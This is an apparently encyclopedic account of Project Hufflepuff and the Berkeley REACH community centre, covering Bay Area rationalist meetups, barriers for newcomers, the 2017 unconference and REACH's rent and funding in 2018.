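# Project Hufflepuff and the Berkeley REACH: two attempts to build community among Bay Area rationalists

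## The Berkeley community and the problem of getting in

Project Hufflepuff and the Berkeley REACH were two attempts to improve the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Raymond Arnold, a longtime organiser among the New York rationalists, launched Project Hufflepuff in 2017 to make the community value reliability, practical help and care for one another. In March 2018 Sarah "Stardust" Spikes, who had volunteered at Arnold's event the year before, rented a former café in Berkeley and opened it as the Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH. Berkeley had the largest concentration of rationalists anywhere, but people who moved there to join them often could not work out how, and both Arnold and Spikes were reacting to this problem.

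The rationalists are people who gathered around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for the study of better reasoning. His series of essays, the Sequences, gave readers a shared vocabulary and left many of them worried that artificial intelligence might one day threaten humanity's survival. Readers in various cities began to hold meetups, which were regular gatherings open to newcomers, often with a talk or an exercise followed by conversation. In Berkeley, the rationalists overlapped heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed effective altruists in 2018 and found that the Bay Area was their most common place of residence, with 234 people, or 9% of respondents, compared with 7% in London and 4% in New York.

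Several organisations had settled in Berkeley by 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) researched the dangers of advanced AI. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on reasoning, and its office was an informal meeting place. Two funders also matter to this history. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made grants to local community organisers, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supported work on risks to humanity's survival.

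### Where people met

Many members lived close together, partly by design. In *OT79*, a July 2017 bulletin on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote that Ward Street was quickly becoming the centre of the Berkeley scene. People there were encouraging this so that as many members as possible could live near each other. Alexander was about to move to the street, and he advertised a three-bedroom house on it for $4,100 a month. The following year, Arnold estimated that about a hundred people from the two movements lived within walking distance of one another, and he knew only half of them.

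Life could be very good for people already inside the community. Sarah Constantin (2017), in *The Craft is Not The Community*, described a haven for people who did not fit in elsewhere, with warm friendships and much mutual support. Members had set up a number of shared houses, and they had a serious plan for a baugruppe, a housing project that its future residents develop together, and early plans for a centre where children could learn outside school. Constantin thought the community might well succeed within ten years at looking after its own members, but that it did badly at projects aimed at the outside world. However, her friends were already her neighbours, and most of what she admired took place in people's homes.

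Much of the socialising happened in group houses shared by community members, who invited people they already knew and trusted. This made it hard for people who didn't already know the residents to get in. Some residents hoped their houses would also serve as community centres, but, as Arnold put it, the people in the house wanted to live their lives and did not always feel like hosting travellers or a meetup.

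Rationalists used to hold regular meetups in a more public place, Cafe la Renaissance, on the ground floor beneath a group house called Event Horizon. MIRI and CFAR had shared an office in the same rooms before the café moved in. The café closed, and in 2017 the space became four hastily built bedrooms.

CFAR's newer office was the obvious substitute, and members held events there for a while, but then the building switched to badge access. When Spikes started a weekly EA meetup in February 2018, CFAR lent her the office for the first few sessions. Attendees had to get through a gate that was sometimes locked, then a locked door, then a locked elevator, and she struggled to get even willing people upstairs. The office was also out of the way for anyone in the south of the city.

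Newcomers could go to public LessWrong meetups in Berkeley and San Francisco, or to EA meetups in the South Bay. But Spikes had never felt that the Berkeley LessWrong meetup was the right place for her, and regular EA meetups were at least an hour away. By her count, there was only one event a year open to the whole community before 2017.

### New York and Berkeley

Arnold's complaint about Berkeley drew on a specific comparison, which he set out in *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon* (2018). The essay asks people to fund Spikes's centre, and that purpose shaped the comparison. Arnold admitted he was biased in favour of REACH and expected to use it a lot himself. He later added a note that his views had changed, without explaining how. Still, the comparison is the most detailed account anyone gave of why a large community might be harder to enter than a small one.

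The New York community had around 30 members and held a public meetup every week, with an hour-long talk, moderated discussion or workshop followed by free conversation. Arnold thought the conversation was the valuable part. The hour of content gave it energy and a sense of purpose, and gave shy people something to do in weeks when few good talkers turned up. Regulars who only wanted to see their friends could come late. Newcomers could see that a community existed and how to take part in it.

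Berkeley had a few hundred members, perhaps ten times as many, but no equivalent. Its meetups were mostly unstructured socialising. There were many talks and workshops, but they took place in what Arnold called "hard-to-find silos". A visitor might come for a big event, such as EA Global (the movement's conference) or the Solstice (a winter ceremony that Arnold had started in New York), get excited, and a few weeks later wonder what to do next. People with connections found the place thriving, while those without them sensed that something was going on but could not tell where.

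Arnold had friends in the Bay Area before he moved and made more once he arrived, but he wrote that Berkeley did not feel like home until he went to a weekly meetup at REACH, several months in. If someone that well connected took months to settle, the problem was probably not just that shy people failed to introduce themselves.

### How the organisers disappeared

Berkeley had trouble finding someone to run a weekly meetup, even though it had many people to draw on. Arnold attributed this to what he called the "Meetup Brain Drain": people who could run one kept emerging there, but were then drawn into other things.

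Suppose an energetic person moves to Berkeley and knows almost nobody. In New York, the only obvious outlet for that energy would be the meetup. Berkeley has many organisations and projects looking for help, in AI risk, rationality training, EA research and start-ups, but a stranger takes time to find them. The lack of a good public meetup is much easier to notice, so the newcomer starts organising one.

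Organising a meetup is hard, skilled work, and new organisers learn from it and gain confidence. They also meet people working on other projects, and soon they have friends who share their interests and perhaps an offer of more exciting work. A public meetup, where people's interests vary, can then be less appealing than an evening with housemates and colleagues who care about the same things. The organisers drift away, and the meetup needs another newcomer to run it.

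Some people would keep welcoming strangers regardless, because they enjoy it. Arnold thought such people were rare and that Berkeley did little to encourage them. Prestige went to those who could tell an exciting story about saving the world, and it was hard to tell one about making a nice home for newcomers. Hosting was not always rewarding in itself, either. Arnold wrote that the guests were clever and friendly, but perhaps less likely than most people to help take out the trash. As a result, a community of 300 people went year after year without a good public way for newcomers to join.

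The loss also took away a place for newcomers to learn. If Arnold's first Solstice had failed, it would only have spoiled an evening for 20 people; by the third year he was running an event for a couple of hundred. Berkeley's organisations had room for a limited number of volunteers and often wanted skills that young arrivals did not have yet. Meetups are one of the few things a beginner can run, and Berkeley did not have enough of them.

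Arnold's only direct evidence for the cycle was "a couple people" he knew who had briefly tried organising and then found something they liked better. The logic is plausible, and it explains why the problem could last for years without anyone wanting it to. But a couple of acquaintances are too few to show how many organisers left for this reason rather than for others, such as tiredness or the lack of a decent room.

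Better support comes from other cities, where a similar drain was easier to see because the people who left also moved house. Evan Gaensbauer, a community organiser in Vancouver, collected several cases in *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018). Seattle lost at least half a dozen members to Berkeley in under two years, organisers among them, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for more than a year. A whole generation of Melbourne rationalists left at once, although the group there recovered. In an exchange that Gaensbauer quotes, the New York writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that departures to Berkeley had caused the New York community to "outright collapse for years". That complicates Arnold's comparison a little. New York's weekly meetup may have been a better front door than anything in Berkeley, but it did not keep the city's organisers from leaving. (Another New Yorker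 replied that the traffic ran both ways, and had several close friends and a spouse from the Bay Area to show for it.)

Arnold returned to prestige in *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* (2019). He used "village" to mean the community as a place to live well, and "mission" to mean its work on a large goal, chiefly reducing the risk of human extinction. New arrivals, he wrote, tend to assume that a single ladder of status runs from the stranger with no friends or skills up to the people who deal regularly with billionaires, so someone who would feel secure in an ordinary town feels behind. Friendships suffer because everyone is too busy for idle time, and many of those best able to run the village soon end up working for the mission. Arnold ranked the mission higher himself, so he did not think this was entirely a mistake, and he doubted that much of it could be fixed. He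 wanted people to be able to earn respect for village work in its own right.

### What new arrivals found

Spikes joined a welcoming committee that came out of Arnold's 2017 event and became the contact for newcomers on a local website, bayrationality.com. Many wrote to ask how to get involved. She could point them to the meetup links already on the site. Beyond that, the best she could do was explain that most of the interesting conversations happened at private events and that she could not invite anyone to other people's parties, then suggest meeting so that she could vouch for them. Few accepted, and she generally never heard from them again.

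The community had appointed someone to let people in, but she had no way to admit them herself. To take up her offer, a stranger had to pass a kind of informal interview, and even then someone else would decide whether to invite them.

Spikes wrote in 2018 that many people already in the Berkeley community, herself included, felt lonely, depressed or anxious, and that people had been raising the subject in public since at least the winter solstice of 2014. She had seen several attempts to address it, but none lasted. Gaensbauer described how Vancouver members came home from CFAR workshops dejected that their own city could not match Berkeley. Spikes replied that the same slump happened in Berkeley, and that the thriving community he imagined there existed only at the workshops. Gaensbauer largely accepted this. Many outsiders came to town only for workshops, reunions and conferences, so they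 saw Berkeley at its liveliest.

An anonymous visitor gave a more uneasy account in *Something about Status Ladders in Berkeley*, after spending about two months around the MIRI and CFAR offices in early 2017. The visitor had attended one CFAR workshop and volunteered at two, so was hardly an outsider. The visitor called the experience largely positive but also scary, and described a clear pecking order that some people near the top denied. People responded to doubts about well-regarded members by asking "Why do you think that?" in a tone that made it clear they thought the doubter was wrong. The visitor never felt at home. The account is hard to weigh because it gives few particulars and the writer deliberately falsified a quarter of the personal details to avoid identification.

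One reply explained the exclusion without appealing to snobbery or brain drain. The commenter pointed out that people can keep up with only so many friends and a party holds only so many guests. Berkeley's events and social circles were already full, so each newcomer displaced someone already there. The hundredth friend a host thought of was always at risk of losing an invitation to a more recent acquaintance. If that is right, kinder hosts would have helped only to a limited extent, and newcomers needed events that didn't require an invitation.

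All of these accounts come from organisers and participants, several of whom were arguing for a remedy, and nobody seems to have measured loneliness in Berkeley directly. The closest measure is a question in the 2018 EA survey about how welcoming people found the movement. Rethink Priorities found relatively low average ratings in the Bay Area and London, the two places with the most respondents, which fits the idea that a big hub can be less welcoming to newcomers. Differences between cities could be large, with 22% of respondents in Berlin finding EA unwelcoming or very unwelcoming, against 4% in Melbourne. But Rethink Priorities also reported that a majority of effective altruists found the movement welcoming, and that new members rated it more highly than long-standing ones did, although the Berkeley accounts would suggest that new members would rate it lower.

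The survey is imprecise evidence for this question because it covered a worldwide movement, and its Bay Area figure mixes Berkeley with San Francisco and the South Bay. It also likely missed the most relevant people, such as those who wrote to Spikes once and gave up. The lower Bay Area rating therefore only mildly supports the organisers. Still, ES and Vaidehi, two East Bay effective altruists who later wrote a guide for visitors, warned that Berkeley "can be a difficult place to navigate for newcomers".

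## Project Hufflepuff: the proposal, the meeting and what followed

Raymond Arnold named his project after a house in the Harry Potter novels, in which an enchanted hat sorts the pupils of a boarding school into four houses by character. Brave pupils go to Gryffindor, clever ones to Ravenclaw, ambitious ones to Slytherin, and patient, loyal and hard-working ones to Hufflepuff. Pottermore's *5 reasons you should be best friends with a Hufflepuff* quotes a line from the hat's song that calls them "unafraid of toil". The house has little prestige, and even the official Harry Potter website's *7 ways Hufflepuff are way better than you realise* starts from its reputation as "a lot o' duffers".

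Rationalists also knew the houses from Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he finished in March 2015. In the novel, according to TV Tropes, Harry's aunt has married a scientist, and Harry arrives at school as a firm believer in experiment. Arnold opened his proposal with two passages from the book. One, from an early chapter, is a joke that Hufflepuff is for "everyone who does the actual work". The other, from a later chapter, is a warning against assuming that the best rationalists all belong in Ravenclaw, since some problems mainly need persistence.

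He had first announced the project on Facebook, then copied the post to LessWrong as *Project Hufflepuff*. He wanted people to notice by reflex when somebody needed help or something needed doing, and then to act. He also wanted them to be happy to do the grunt work behind events, and to build teamwork and mentoring into new projects from the start. He wanted people to be kind while holding each other to high standards, rather than politely agreeing to disagree, because he thought this helped them learn more and have better ideas. He hoped that by 2019 this behaviour would be among the first things people associated with the rationality community.

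### One problem or several?

Arnold made the full case for the project in *Project Hufflepuff: Planting the Flag* (2017), before a visit to Berkeley that April. He described himself as a Ravenclaw and Slytherin by nature who had spent several years deliberately learning Hufflepuff skills.

Arnold wrote that many members were lonely, even in Berkeley. Small problems that were fairly easy to fix persisted because nobody gave them the time. People got more credit for starting a project than for helping with someone else's, so a typical meetup depended on one tired organiser who suspected it would collapse without them. Newcomers often found the culture impenetrable. Many members sounded disdainful to others, which he thought was bad for understanding as well as for friendship. Even EA Global, where people put enormous effort into logistics, involved a draining last-minute scramble.

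His final complaint was about a norm he partly admired. The community told people to make sure their own needs were met, as a defence against pressure to conform. Arnold thought this had gone too far, because people often made choices that suited them and left others with the cost. His clearest example came from group houses. A resident would decide to leave, sometimes in the middle of a signed lease, and everyone acted as though the people who stayed had to find a replacement and cover the rent. After this had happened a few times, the remaining residents worried about affording the house and newcomers no longer wanted to move in. A member of the Kernel Project, a rationalist community in Manchester, later commented that three housemates there had left owing about £3,000. (People skip out on rent everywhere, so it is hard to know how much of this to blame on rationalists.)

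Arnold believed that all these faults added up to a single cultural problem, which was that the community did not understand or respect Hufflepuff skills enough. Members who were good at ideas and strategy did not think they should learn emotional and practical skills, and left them to specialists. They also tended to drop social customs that looked silly before finding out what they were for. People who did have these skills concluded that the community was not for them, which made the shortage worse.

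If Arnold was right, the faults should rise and fall together, so groups that honour their helpers should also be less lonely, more courteous and easier to join. Raising the status of practical work should reduce problems that nobody had tackled directly, such as loneliness. People with practical skills should also be leaving, or never joining, and giving lack of appreciation as their reason. Nobody seems to have collected this evidence. Arnold relied on conversations and his experience of two cities, and acknowledged how limited that was. He thought it 75% likely that there was one underlying thing, which he called the "invisible badger" after Hufflepuff's emblem.

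Arnold's theory explains well why meetup organisers left for more exciting work, since hosting earned so little respect. It explains the scramble at EA Global less well, because one commenter, who ran a local LessWrong group, thought that beginners planning a big event are bound to scramble and that they become calmer with experience. Loneliness may fit the theory least, because, as Arnold himself said, adults in cities often find friendship hard.

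A commenter gave the best support for a shared cause by describing how one attitude could produce several of the faults. Someone comes to a meetup and lectures people without noticing that they are listening only out of politeness. The regulars see this as something to tolerate, so they learn to keep away and nobody helps the person improve. Newcomers, who haven't learned to keep away, get the lecture and leave thinking the community is like this. The commenter pointed out that rationalists put great effort into improving their thinking and could put some of it into learning to notice how listeners react.

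This is plausible, but it would not explain the unpaid rent. It may not be specific to rationalists either. Another commenter saw free software projects undervaluing the same skills, so the cause, if there is one, could be something technical volunteer groups share.

### Two audiences

Arnold was writing for two groups with opposite concerns. People already inclined to Hufflepuff virtues did not feel welcome, while many Ravenclaws and Slytherins feared losing what made the community valuable to them. He aimed one post in the series at the second group, especially readers who saw themselves as lone heroes, like the eleven-year-old Harry of the fan novel. He stressed hard work because it was the part of Hufflepuff those readers could already respect.

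One commenter found this one-dimensional, arguing that hard workers tend to burn out within a few years unless someone does the emotional labour of helping them work out what they want and smoothing over their clashes with others. Arnold revised the end of the post and promised to say more about emotional work later. Another reader thought it was simple economics, and that anyone who wants more of a behaviour should reward it more. Arnold replied that this was one of the project's aims, because people who were good at looking after others did not feel valued, so they stayed away, and the people who remained were lonely and burnt out.

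In another post, Arnold considered who "the community" was. He separated a loose "rationalsphere" of overlapping groups, many of whose members did not want to belong to a community, from the people who did. He sorted their aims into seeking truth, having an impact on the world and doing a good job of being human, and he thought poor interpersonal skills were holding back all three. He expected people to weigh the trade-offs and form clusters with different needs, not to all adopt the same norms.

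A reader objected that the three aims were not equal. The reader said a group that worked on impact and compassion but cared little for truth might be good, but would not feel like "our people". Arnold answered that truthseeking and the ability to act were both so scarce that if people were fighting over which norms should win, everyone had already lost. Months later, the reader wrote that they disliked this answer because Arnold was arguing for a shift in the community's priorities while suggesting that the community was in no position to argue about them.

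### The unconference

On 28 April 2017, about 40 people came to the common space of the MIRI and CFAR office in Berkeley for what Arnold called the Hufflepuff Unconference. The participants set much of the agenda. Arnold had hoped to attract sceptics as well as supporters.

Arnold opened with a story about New York. In 2012 the rationalists there took on many hard projects that would probably fail, reasoning that the possible gains were large and they would learn something anyway. They did learn, but two years later the projects were failing or wearing people out, and nobody was well enough to look after anyone else. He later told a commenter that the real trouble was everyone failing at the same time. When he visited Berkeley's Solstice in 2014, he assumed such a big community must be thriving, but the theme of the evening was that people kept moving to the Bay for a community that wasn't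 there.

Arnold disliked meetings about meetings, which in his experience produced complaints and at best a month of enthusiasm, so he asked for specific experiments that people would commit to. He also told everyone to ask what a speaker meant by "Hufflepuff" whenever they heard the word, because he had found that people who seemed to agree with him meant quite different things.

The evening began with five minutes of silent thinking, which Arnold hoped would stop the quickest talkers from dominating. Some people found it intimidating, and he thought it had left people short of energy. Two-minute talks followed, then two rounds of small discussions. The topics included welcoming newcomers, running events, making it more fun to help, and people who burden others. There was also a session of circling, in which people sit in a circle and talk about how they feel at that moment. Arnold put off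 a proposed discussion of outreach because he wanted to make the community good before anyone brought more people into it.

The discussion of drawbacks was mostly about small, repeated annoyances. A slightly grating guest would often be glad to change, but telling them is awkward, so the host stops inviting them. As a result, people who are still working on their social skills live in fear of being excluded. The group suggested that hosts state their norms openly and remind people of them without fuss. Arnold liked this but warned that hosts might enforce the rules mainly against people they weren't close to.

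By the end, people had put their names to several plans:

| Plan | Who proposed it or took it on | What they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Norms for events | Jane Joyce, Tilia Bell | Hosts state what they expect and give low-key reminders |
| Welcoming Committee | Mandy Souza, Tessa Alexanian | Volunteers go to events to greet people; a better local website |
| Communication workshops | Mike Plotz, Jonathan Wallis | Regular practice with individual feedback |
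| More circling | Qiaochu and others | Try it again, perhaps with more experienced groups |
| Easy ways to help | Oliver Habryka | Small, enjoyable jobs for newcomers, with public thanks |
| Following up | Sarah Spikes | Pester anyone who has agreed to a deadline |

Arnold planned a second unconference for July, on starting new projects and completing long ones to a high standard. After that he wanted to hold one roughly every three months and use each to check what had come of the last. It is unclear whether the July meeting took place. In 2018 Spikes mentioned Project Hufflepuff "meetings", but she described only the April unconference.

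Her post also says that the Welcoming Committee made sure larger, open events happened every few months. The committee took over the website bayrationality.com, drew up if-then plans for being more welcoming, and started a discussion about writing down the norms of different groups. Several of the events and meetup series suggested at the meetings failed, partly because there was no convenient place to hold them. Spikes later tried to provide one with REACH.

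This is a committee member's account of her own committee, but even taken at face value, it doesn't quite fit the theory of a single cause. A few volunteers started more open events without first changing what the community respected, and other ideas failed partly because they lacked a room. Arnold could answer that a more Hufflepuff community would have solved a dull problem like a missing room years earlier. But Spikes's list of achievements has very little to do with reliability or emotional care, which were central to the original proposal and are much harder to organise.

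### Objections

A commenter called sdr, who had a background in start-ups, thought that more goodwill could make things worse. By sdr's count, at least three people in the Bay regularly approached newcomers with one-sided requests, such as asking them to translate something for free, build a website or donate to a cause. They were less blatant with long-standing members. People who gave too much could not keep it up, and sdr knew two who had left the Bay for this reason. In sdr's view, the norm of looking after one's own needs had developed partly as a defence, and any extra generosity that Arnold created would go to the people who were best at asking for it.

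Arnold called this "a pretty major issue" that the project would have to resolve, though he was wary of armchair sociology and did not fully endorse the theory. One reader proposed that members owe services to the community, such as bringing food to a potluck or volunteering at Solstice, but not private favours, such as fixing another member's work website. Another doubted that a clumsy request shows bad intent, since many newcomers have never learned how to ask for things or how to say no. It is hard to judge how common the behaviour was, because sdr described three incidents and withheld the details so that nobody could identify the people involved.

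Another critic, on the edge of the Berkeley community, rejected the goal itself. This person thought that attempts to make people more sociable tend to create oppressive environments, and that whatever repelled outsiders about rationalists was worth keeping. Arnold agreed that enforced sociability can be oppressive, but he knew clever people who stayed away because of things unrelated to good conversation. He also thought that a community which rewarded only cleverness would meet neither people's emotional needs nor its own larger goals.

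A reader of the lone-heroes post predicted that Ravenclaws would write a book about building better communities, other Ravenclaws would each read it alone, and nothing more would happen. The reader then admitted to feeling inspired by the post but doing nothing about it. Someone else pointed out that an unconference was coming, which reminded Arnold that he had forgotten to link to it in the post.

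Another commenter thought the project well worth trying, "other than the part where it means Raemon moves to The Bay" (Raemon is Arnold's name on LessWrong). New York would lose yet another organiser to Berkeley. Arnold replied about a diagram in the post but didn't address the move, which he went on to make. Two years later he advised anyone thinking of moving to Berkeley to find a replacement for themselves first.

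### From one project to many islands

By 2018 Arnold had given up on the project as a solution. In *Project Hufflepuff* (2018), an introduction to the series, he wrote that he still believed everything he had thought at the start, including that something was actively filtering reliable people out of the community. But he now proposed a "Public Archipelago", in which different groups would be like islands, each with its own standards. His own group would expect people to become more conscientious and trustworthy, as well as better at seeking truth and acting on their own initiative.

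This answered the objection about oppressive sociability, since nobody would have to live on Arnold's island. It also fit his point at the unconference that some norms make sense only when enough people practise them together, since it is easier to find a dozen willing people than to convert a whole city. However, it did less for newcomers. An island with high standards has to choose its members, and a stranger with no friends would still have to find one that would accept them, which had been the difficulty with group houses.

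In his 2019 essay on the village and the mission, Arnold returned to the question of who belongs. He had said at the unconference that the rationalists could not be a community for everyone. In the essay he argued that a village must take care of its members with limited resources, so it needs some kind of boundary. He thought everyone should have to contribute something, but little enough that a person could manage it through a long illness or depression, and that people who contribute more should get more back. This partly answers sdr's warning.

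Arnold also argued that this village depended on the mission. Land, family and shared work used to hold villages together, but they no longer do so automatically. He had watched groups of atheists try to build something like a church and fail because their members had too little in common. Berkeley drew much of its energy from a shared purpose. Even so, he wanted some people to work on the village for its own sake, not as a quiet way of recruiting for the mission.

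One commenter thought Arnold had romanticised old villages, because most settlements in history were short-lived places, such as mining towns and garrisons, that existed for a single resource or purpose. The villages that lasted had several industries and a lot of intermarriage. By that standard, a community concentrated in technology and a single mission looks more like a mining town than a lasting village.

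Another commenter argued that a village centred on the mission would distort people's judgement. Someone who earns a living from the mission already has a reason to believe in it, and if their home and family also depend on it, any criticism of the mission feels like a threat to the home. The commenter thought that only people with long training in letting go of such attachments could avoid this, and guessed that the community had fewer than ten. Arnold called this the strongest argument he could see for a village that was not centred on the mission, but he was not sure it persuaded him, because people would become too attached to anything a village was built around. His best guess was to build it around truthseeking.

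A further reply quoted the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby on why that might not work. He argued that when people belong to a group because they share certain scientific beliefs, anyone who revises those beliefs looks disloyal and risks losing friends and work. Another reader suggested that the group could centre on the habit of changing one's mind in response to evidence, but people might then compete to show how dramatically they could change their minds over trifles.

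Nobody showed that any of this had distorted anyone's thinking in Berkeley, but the conditions for it existed, since many members had colleagues, housemates and friends who all cared about the same cause. Salaries would still come from the same sources even if truthseeking became the official centre of the village.

Arnold had picked 2019 as the year by which Hufflepuff virtues would seem typical of the community. In that year's essay he wrote that the village "still struggles to take care of its own people" and that readers probably shouldn't move to Berkeley for the village. One commenter had mostly given up on Berkeley as a village, believing that the people who moved there were mostly bad at village life.

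The question of respect came up again after the pandemic, when a commenter on the essay described an informal experiment with snacks. People were overjoyed when the commenter volunteered to bring food to their events, and happily handed over money without asking for receipts. But at a monthly event where the commenter also paid for the food, the number of people who said thanks fell from many to a handful within six months, even though the food was getting better.

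In November 2025 a LessWrong reader asked whether anyone on the site had described the Hufflepuff type concisely and more or less completely. The closest description the reader could find, *Planting the Flag*, seemed incomplete.

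## Opening, running and paying for REACH

Sarah Spikes began thinking about a community centre in December 2017, and her first idea was to buy a disused church. She soon decided that the money would be hard to raise and she should try the idea in a rented space first. She wanted a place where people could hold events, work alongside each other during the day, drop in without a plan and bring their children to play. She also wanted it to be the default spot for two people to meet and talk about rationality or EA, and a place where travellers could sleep.

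Spikes had studied computer science at Stanford and worked at Google. Until February 2018 she was a software developer at CEA, where several colleagues liked the idea, but a local building didn't fit her job or CEA's role of coordinating a worldwide movement. In June 2018 she wrote that most of the community members she asked thought somebody should do it, though it would be a lot of work. But in a LessWrong comment under the name stardust, she recalled that most "high-status" people had told her that her ambitious project, evidently REACH, was doomed to fail. She may have been thinking of different people in the two accounts.

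REACH was, in Arnold's later terms, a village project, and its founder was also unconvinced by the main mission that had brought many of her neighbours to Berkeley. Posting on the EA Forum as sdspikes, she wrote that the people she had talked to at MIRI and CFAR had not persuaded her that AI was a serious danger, except through deliberate human misuse.

### Renting the old café

The ground floor of Event Horizon was about to become available, and Spikes sublet it for March 2018. She paid the $4,500 rent herself and spent about another $1,000 on snacks, office supplies and other necessities. Oliver Habryka, who had offered at the Hufflepuff Unconference to find small jobs for newcomers, helped her secure the space. Other volunteers cleaned and moved furniture. In May two members gave REACH their old SUV, which Spikes used to collect cheap furniture she found online.

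According to *Meetup Schelling Cafe*, an old notice for a Saturday gathering at the café, people met there mainly to socialise and often went upstairs to Event Horizon when they wanted to do serious work. The address, 3045 Shattuck Avenue, was near a train station and within walking distance of many members' homes.

Spikes later called the decision somewhat impulsive. She had got used to buying things without checking her bank balance on a programmer's salary, and she thought this habit might have been crucial to starting REACH. A more careful person would probably have waited for a grant, and the first two funders she approached turned her down.

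### What people could do there

By June REACH was hosting three to six events a week. Spikes moved her EA meetup there, and other people ran rationalist meditation, meetups on biological risks, game days and musical theatre karaoke. EA meetups drew 10 to 25 people, and game days drew closer to 40 over the course of the event. At least 100 people came to the LessWrong relaunch party in early April, which spread upstairs into Event Horizon. A statistics study group moved to a house nearer its members, and regular programming help ended because few people came.

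REACH did not charge hosts for free public events. For a private event that took over the main room, Spikes asked for a contribution of around $100. She wanted to oversee a new host's first one or two large events, after which the host could run them without her. One respondent to a survey that July said co-hosting at REACH had made running a meetup feel less intimidating. Arnold thought Berkeley's beginners lacked this kind of practice.

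On most days, between three and ten people came to work on their own projects alongside each other. Sometimes they worked together in 25-minute stretches, with five-minute breaks for exercise and chat. On other days, only Spikes and her volunteers were there. The space suited people who were happy to work on a laptop on a couch, but it was bad for video calls because the internet in the side room was unreliable.

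REACH also had two guest rooms for people who needed to stay for a few days or weeks. Guests filled them about 25% of the time in March, 60% in April and 75 to 80% in May. Some complained that the rooms weren't very polished, and Spikes replied that people who wanted polish should use Airbnb. Regular visitors weren't sure whether they should talk to the guests, and couldn't always tell whether a side room was free for a private conversation or somebody was sleeping in it. When the rooms were nearly full for EA Global, Spikes was busy volunteering at the conference and didn't know whether she had enough sheets and towels.

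REACH failed most clearly at being a good place for children. Sound carried through the rooms, and there wasn't space for both noisy games and quiet discussions. The community had far more adults than children, so the adults' events came first. Spikes was less sure whether REACH had become the default place to meet, as she had hoped, although some people did use it that way.

### From savings to pledges

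In March Spikes applied to CEA for a community building grant, and at the beginning of April she heard that she hadn't got it. CEA's reasons were that her Berkeley group was new and had no track record, and that she had not defined success and failure clearly enough. She paid April's rent herself too, which brought her own spending to about $10,000 if the rent was unchanged.

She then asked for monthly pledges on Patreon, a crowdfunding website. Scott Alexander publicised the appeal on Slate Star Codex, and Arnold and the blogger Ben Hoffman also promoted it. Pledges passed $2,500 a month in just over two weeks. Together with one-time gifts and payments from overnight guests, they barely covered the rent. By June REACH had 93 patrons and about 30 one-time donors, and some people were probably in both groups.

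One reader asked whether the rooms could pay for the building. Spikes thought they could, but only if she ran the place more like an Airbnb and raised the prices, and higher prices would defeat the purpose of having the rooms. She also wanted to keep entry cheap, so she didn't want to rely on fees for events or desks. Patreon let people who could afford it pay for those who couldn't, but the income depended on goodwill, and patrons could cancel at any time.

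BERI, which Spikes had approached in early April, also turned her down, at least partly because REACH was not yet a 501(c)(3), the US legal status for charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts. Without a grant she could not pay herself, so she took another job for two days a week. She estimated that managing REACH took 10 to 30 hours a week.

In June the landlady raised the rent from $4,500 to $6,000. Spikes had expected an increase only in August, with a new lease, and wondered whether this one was legal. She panicked for a few days before one-time gifts covered the difference. The landlady also wanted to know by 1 July whether Spikes would sign a one-year lease.

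### Two days to raise the money

Cody Wild, Tessa Alexanian and Arnold published an appeal two days before the deadline, asking for another $2,260 a month in pledges or about $27,000 at once. They wrote that without the money, REACH would lose the building at the end of July and close indefinitely. Of the monthly amount, $900 was for rent, and the rest would go towards what they considered the real cost of keeping the place running.

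They had looked at other buildings. Turning a house into a community centre would need a city permit, which would take five to eight months at best. Some commercial premises cost less per square foot, but the owners typically wanted leases of three to five years, which was too long for a project that was not yet established.

Readers responded quickly. One raised a monthly donation to $600, and others gave $10 or $20, including people who lived far away and weren't sure they would ever use the place. Pledges soon passed $5,000 a month, which Spikes called the bare minimum for making rent; she put the sustainable figure at about $6,600. One commenter had watched three community institutions in a few years fail to raise money until they were about to shut, and then suddenly get it. The commenter thought this made sense for donors, who will give more when their gift might decide whether something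 survives, but it meant that organisers had to come close to shutting before they got enough help.

REACH raised about $18,000 in one-time gifts that June, according to the *Berkeley REACH Supporters Update* (2018), published in September. It paid an $11,000 deposit and took a 13-month lease, from 1 August 2018 to 31 August 2019. This was risky because its patrons could leave at any time. Monthly pledges ranged from $4,400 to $5,600 over the summer and stood at $4,478 in September. The rooms brought in about another $1,500.

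How well this covered the rent depends on the amount set in the new lease. The landlady had asked for $6,000 a month, but the deposit was exactly two months' rent at $5,500 a month. REACH's tax return for 2019, summarised in Intellispect's *Berkeley Rationality And Effective Altruism Community Hub Incorporat*, also gives $66,000 for rent, utilities and maintenance, which is $5,500 a month for twelve months. The landlady may therefore have agreed to $5,500, although $66,000 would also cover eleven months at $6,000.

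| One month, September 2018 | Rent of $5,500 | Rent of $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Patreon pledges | $4,478 | $4,478 |
| Guest rooms (approximate) | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Total income | $5,978 | $5,978 |
| Left after rent | $478 | −$22 |

This would also have to cover Patreon's fees, snacks, repairs and all other expenses. Even at the lower rent, REACH could not have paid a manager for more than a few hours a week. It still made some improvements that summer, probably with help from the one-time gifts and the months when pledges were higher.

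### Grants at the second attempt

Funders who had refused Spikes in the spring supported her by the end of the year. She listed three awards:

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERI | October 2018 | $24,000 | Operations for 2018–2019 |
| EA Meta Fund | November 2018 | $5,000 | Work on the REACH Panel |
| CEA | December 2018 | $14,000 | Rent |

The EA Meta Fund supported projects that helped the EA movement itself grow or work better. By the time Spikes drew up her list, $10,000 of BERI's money had gone to her salary as REACH's manager. CEA's grant would cover about two and a half months' rent. The three awards totaled $43,000, while a year of pledges at September's rate would bring in about $54,000, so REACH still depended more on its patrons than on institutions.

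Spikes attributed CEA's first refusal to a lack of data and metrics. By her second application, ordinary donors had made it possible for her to lease a space and collect months of attendance records. She also said that dealing with several funders was difficult because it was unclear when to apply to which, each asked different questions, and she had to decide whether to sign a lease before she knew if a grant was coming. She coped mostly by using Patreon, though she doubted that it would work for every organiser.

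### How many people came

Counting visitors was awkward in a place meant to feel informal. Spikes tried a shared spreadsheet and an online form before settling on pen and paper. More people signed when the sheet nearly blocked the entrance, but she disliked greeting visitors with an obstacle, so she moved it somewhere less obtrusive and accepted worse data.

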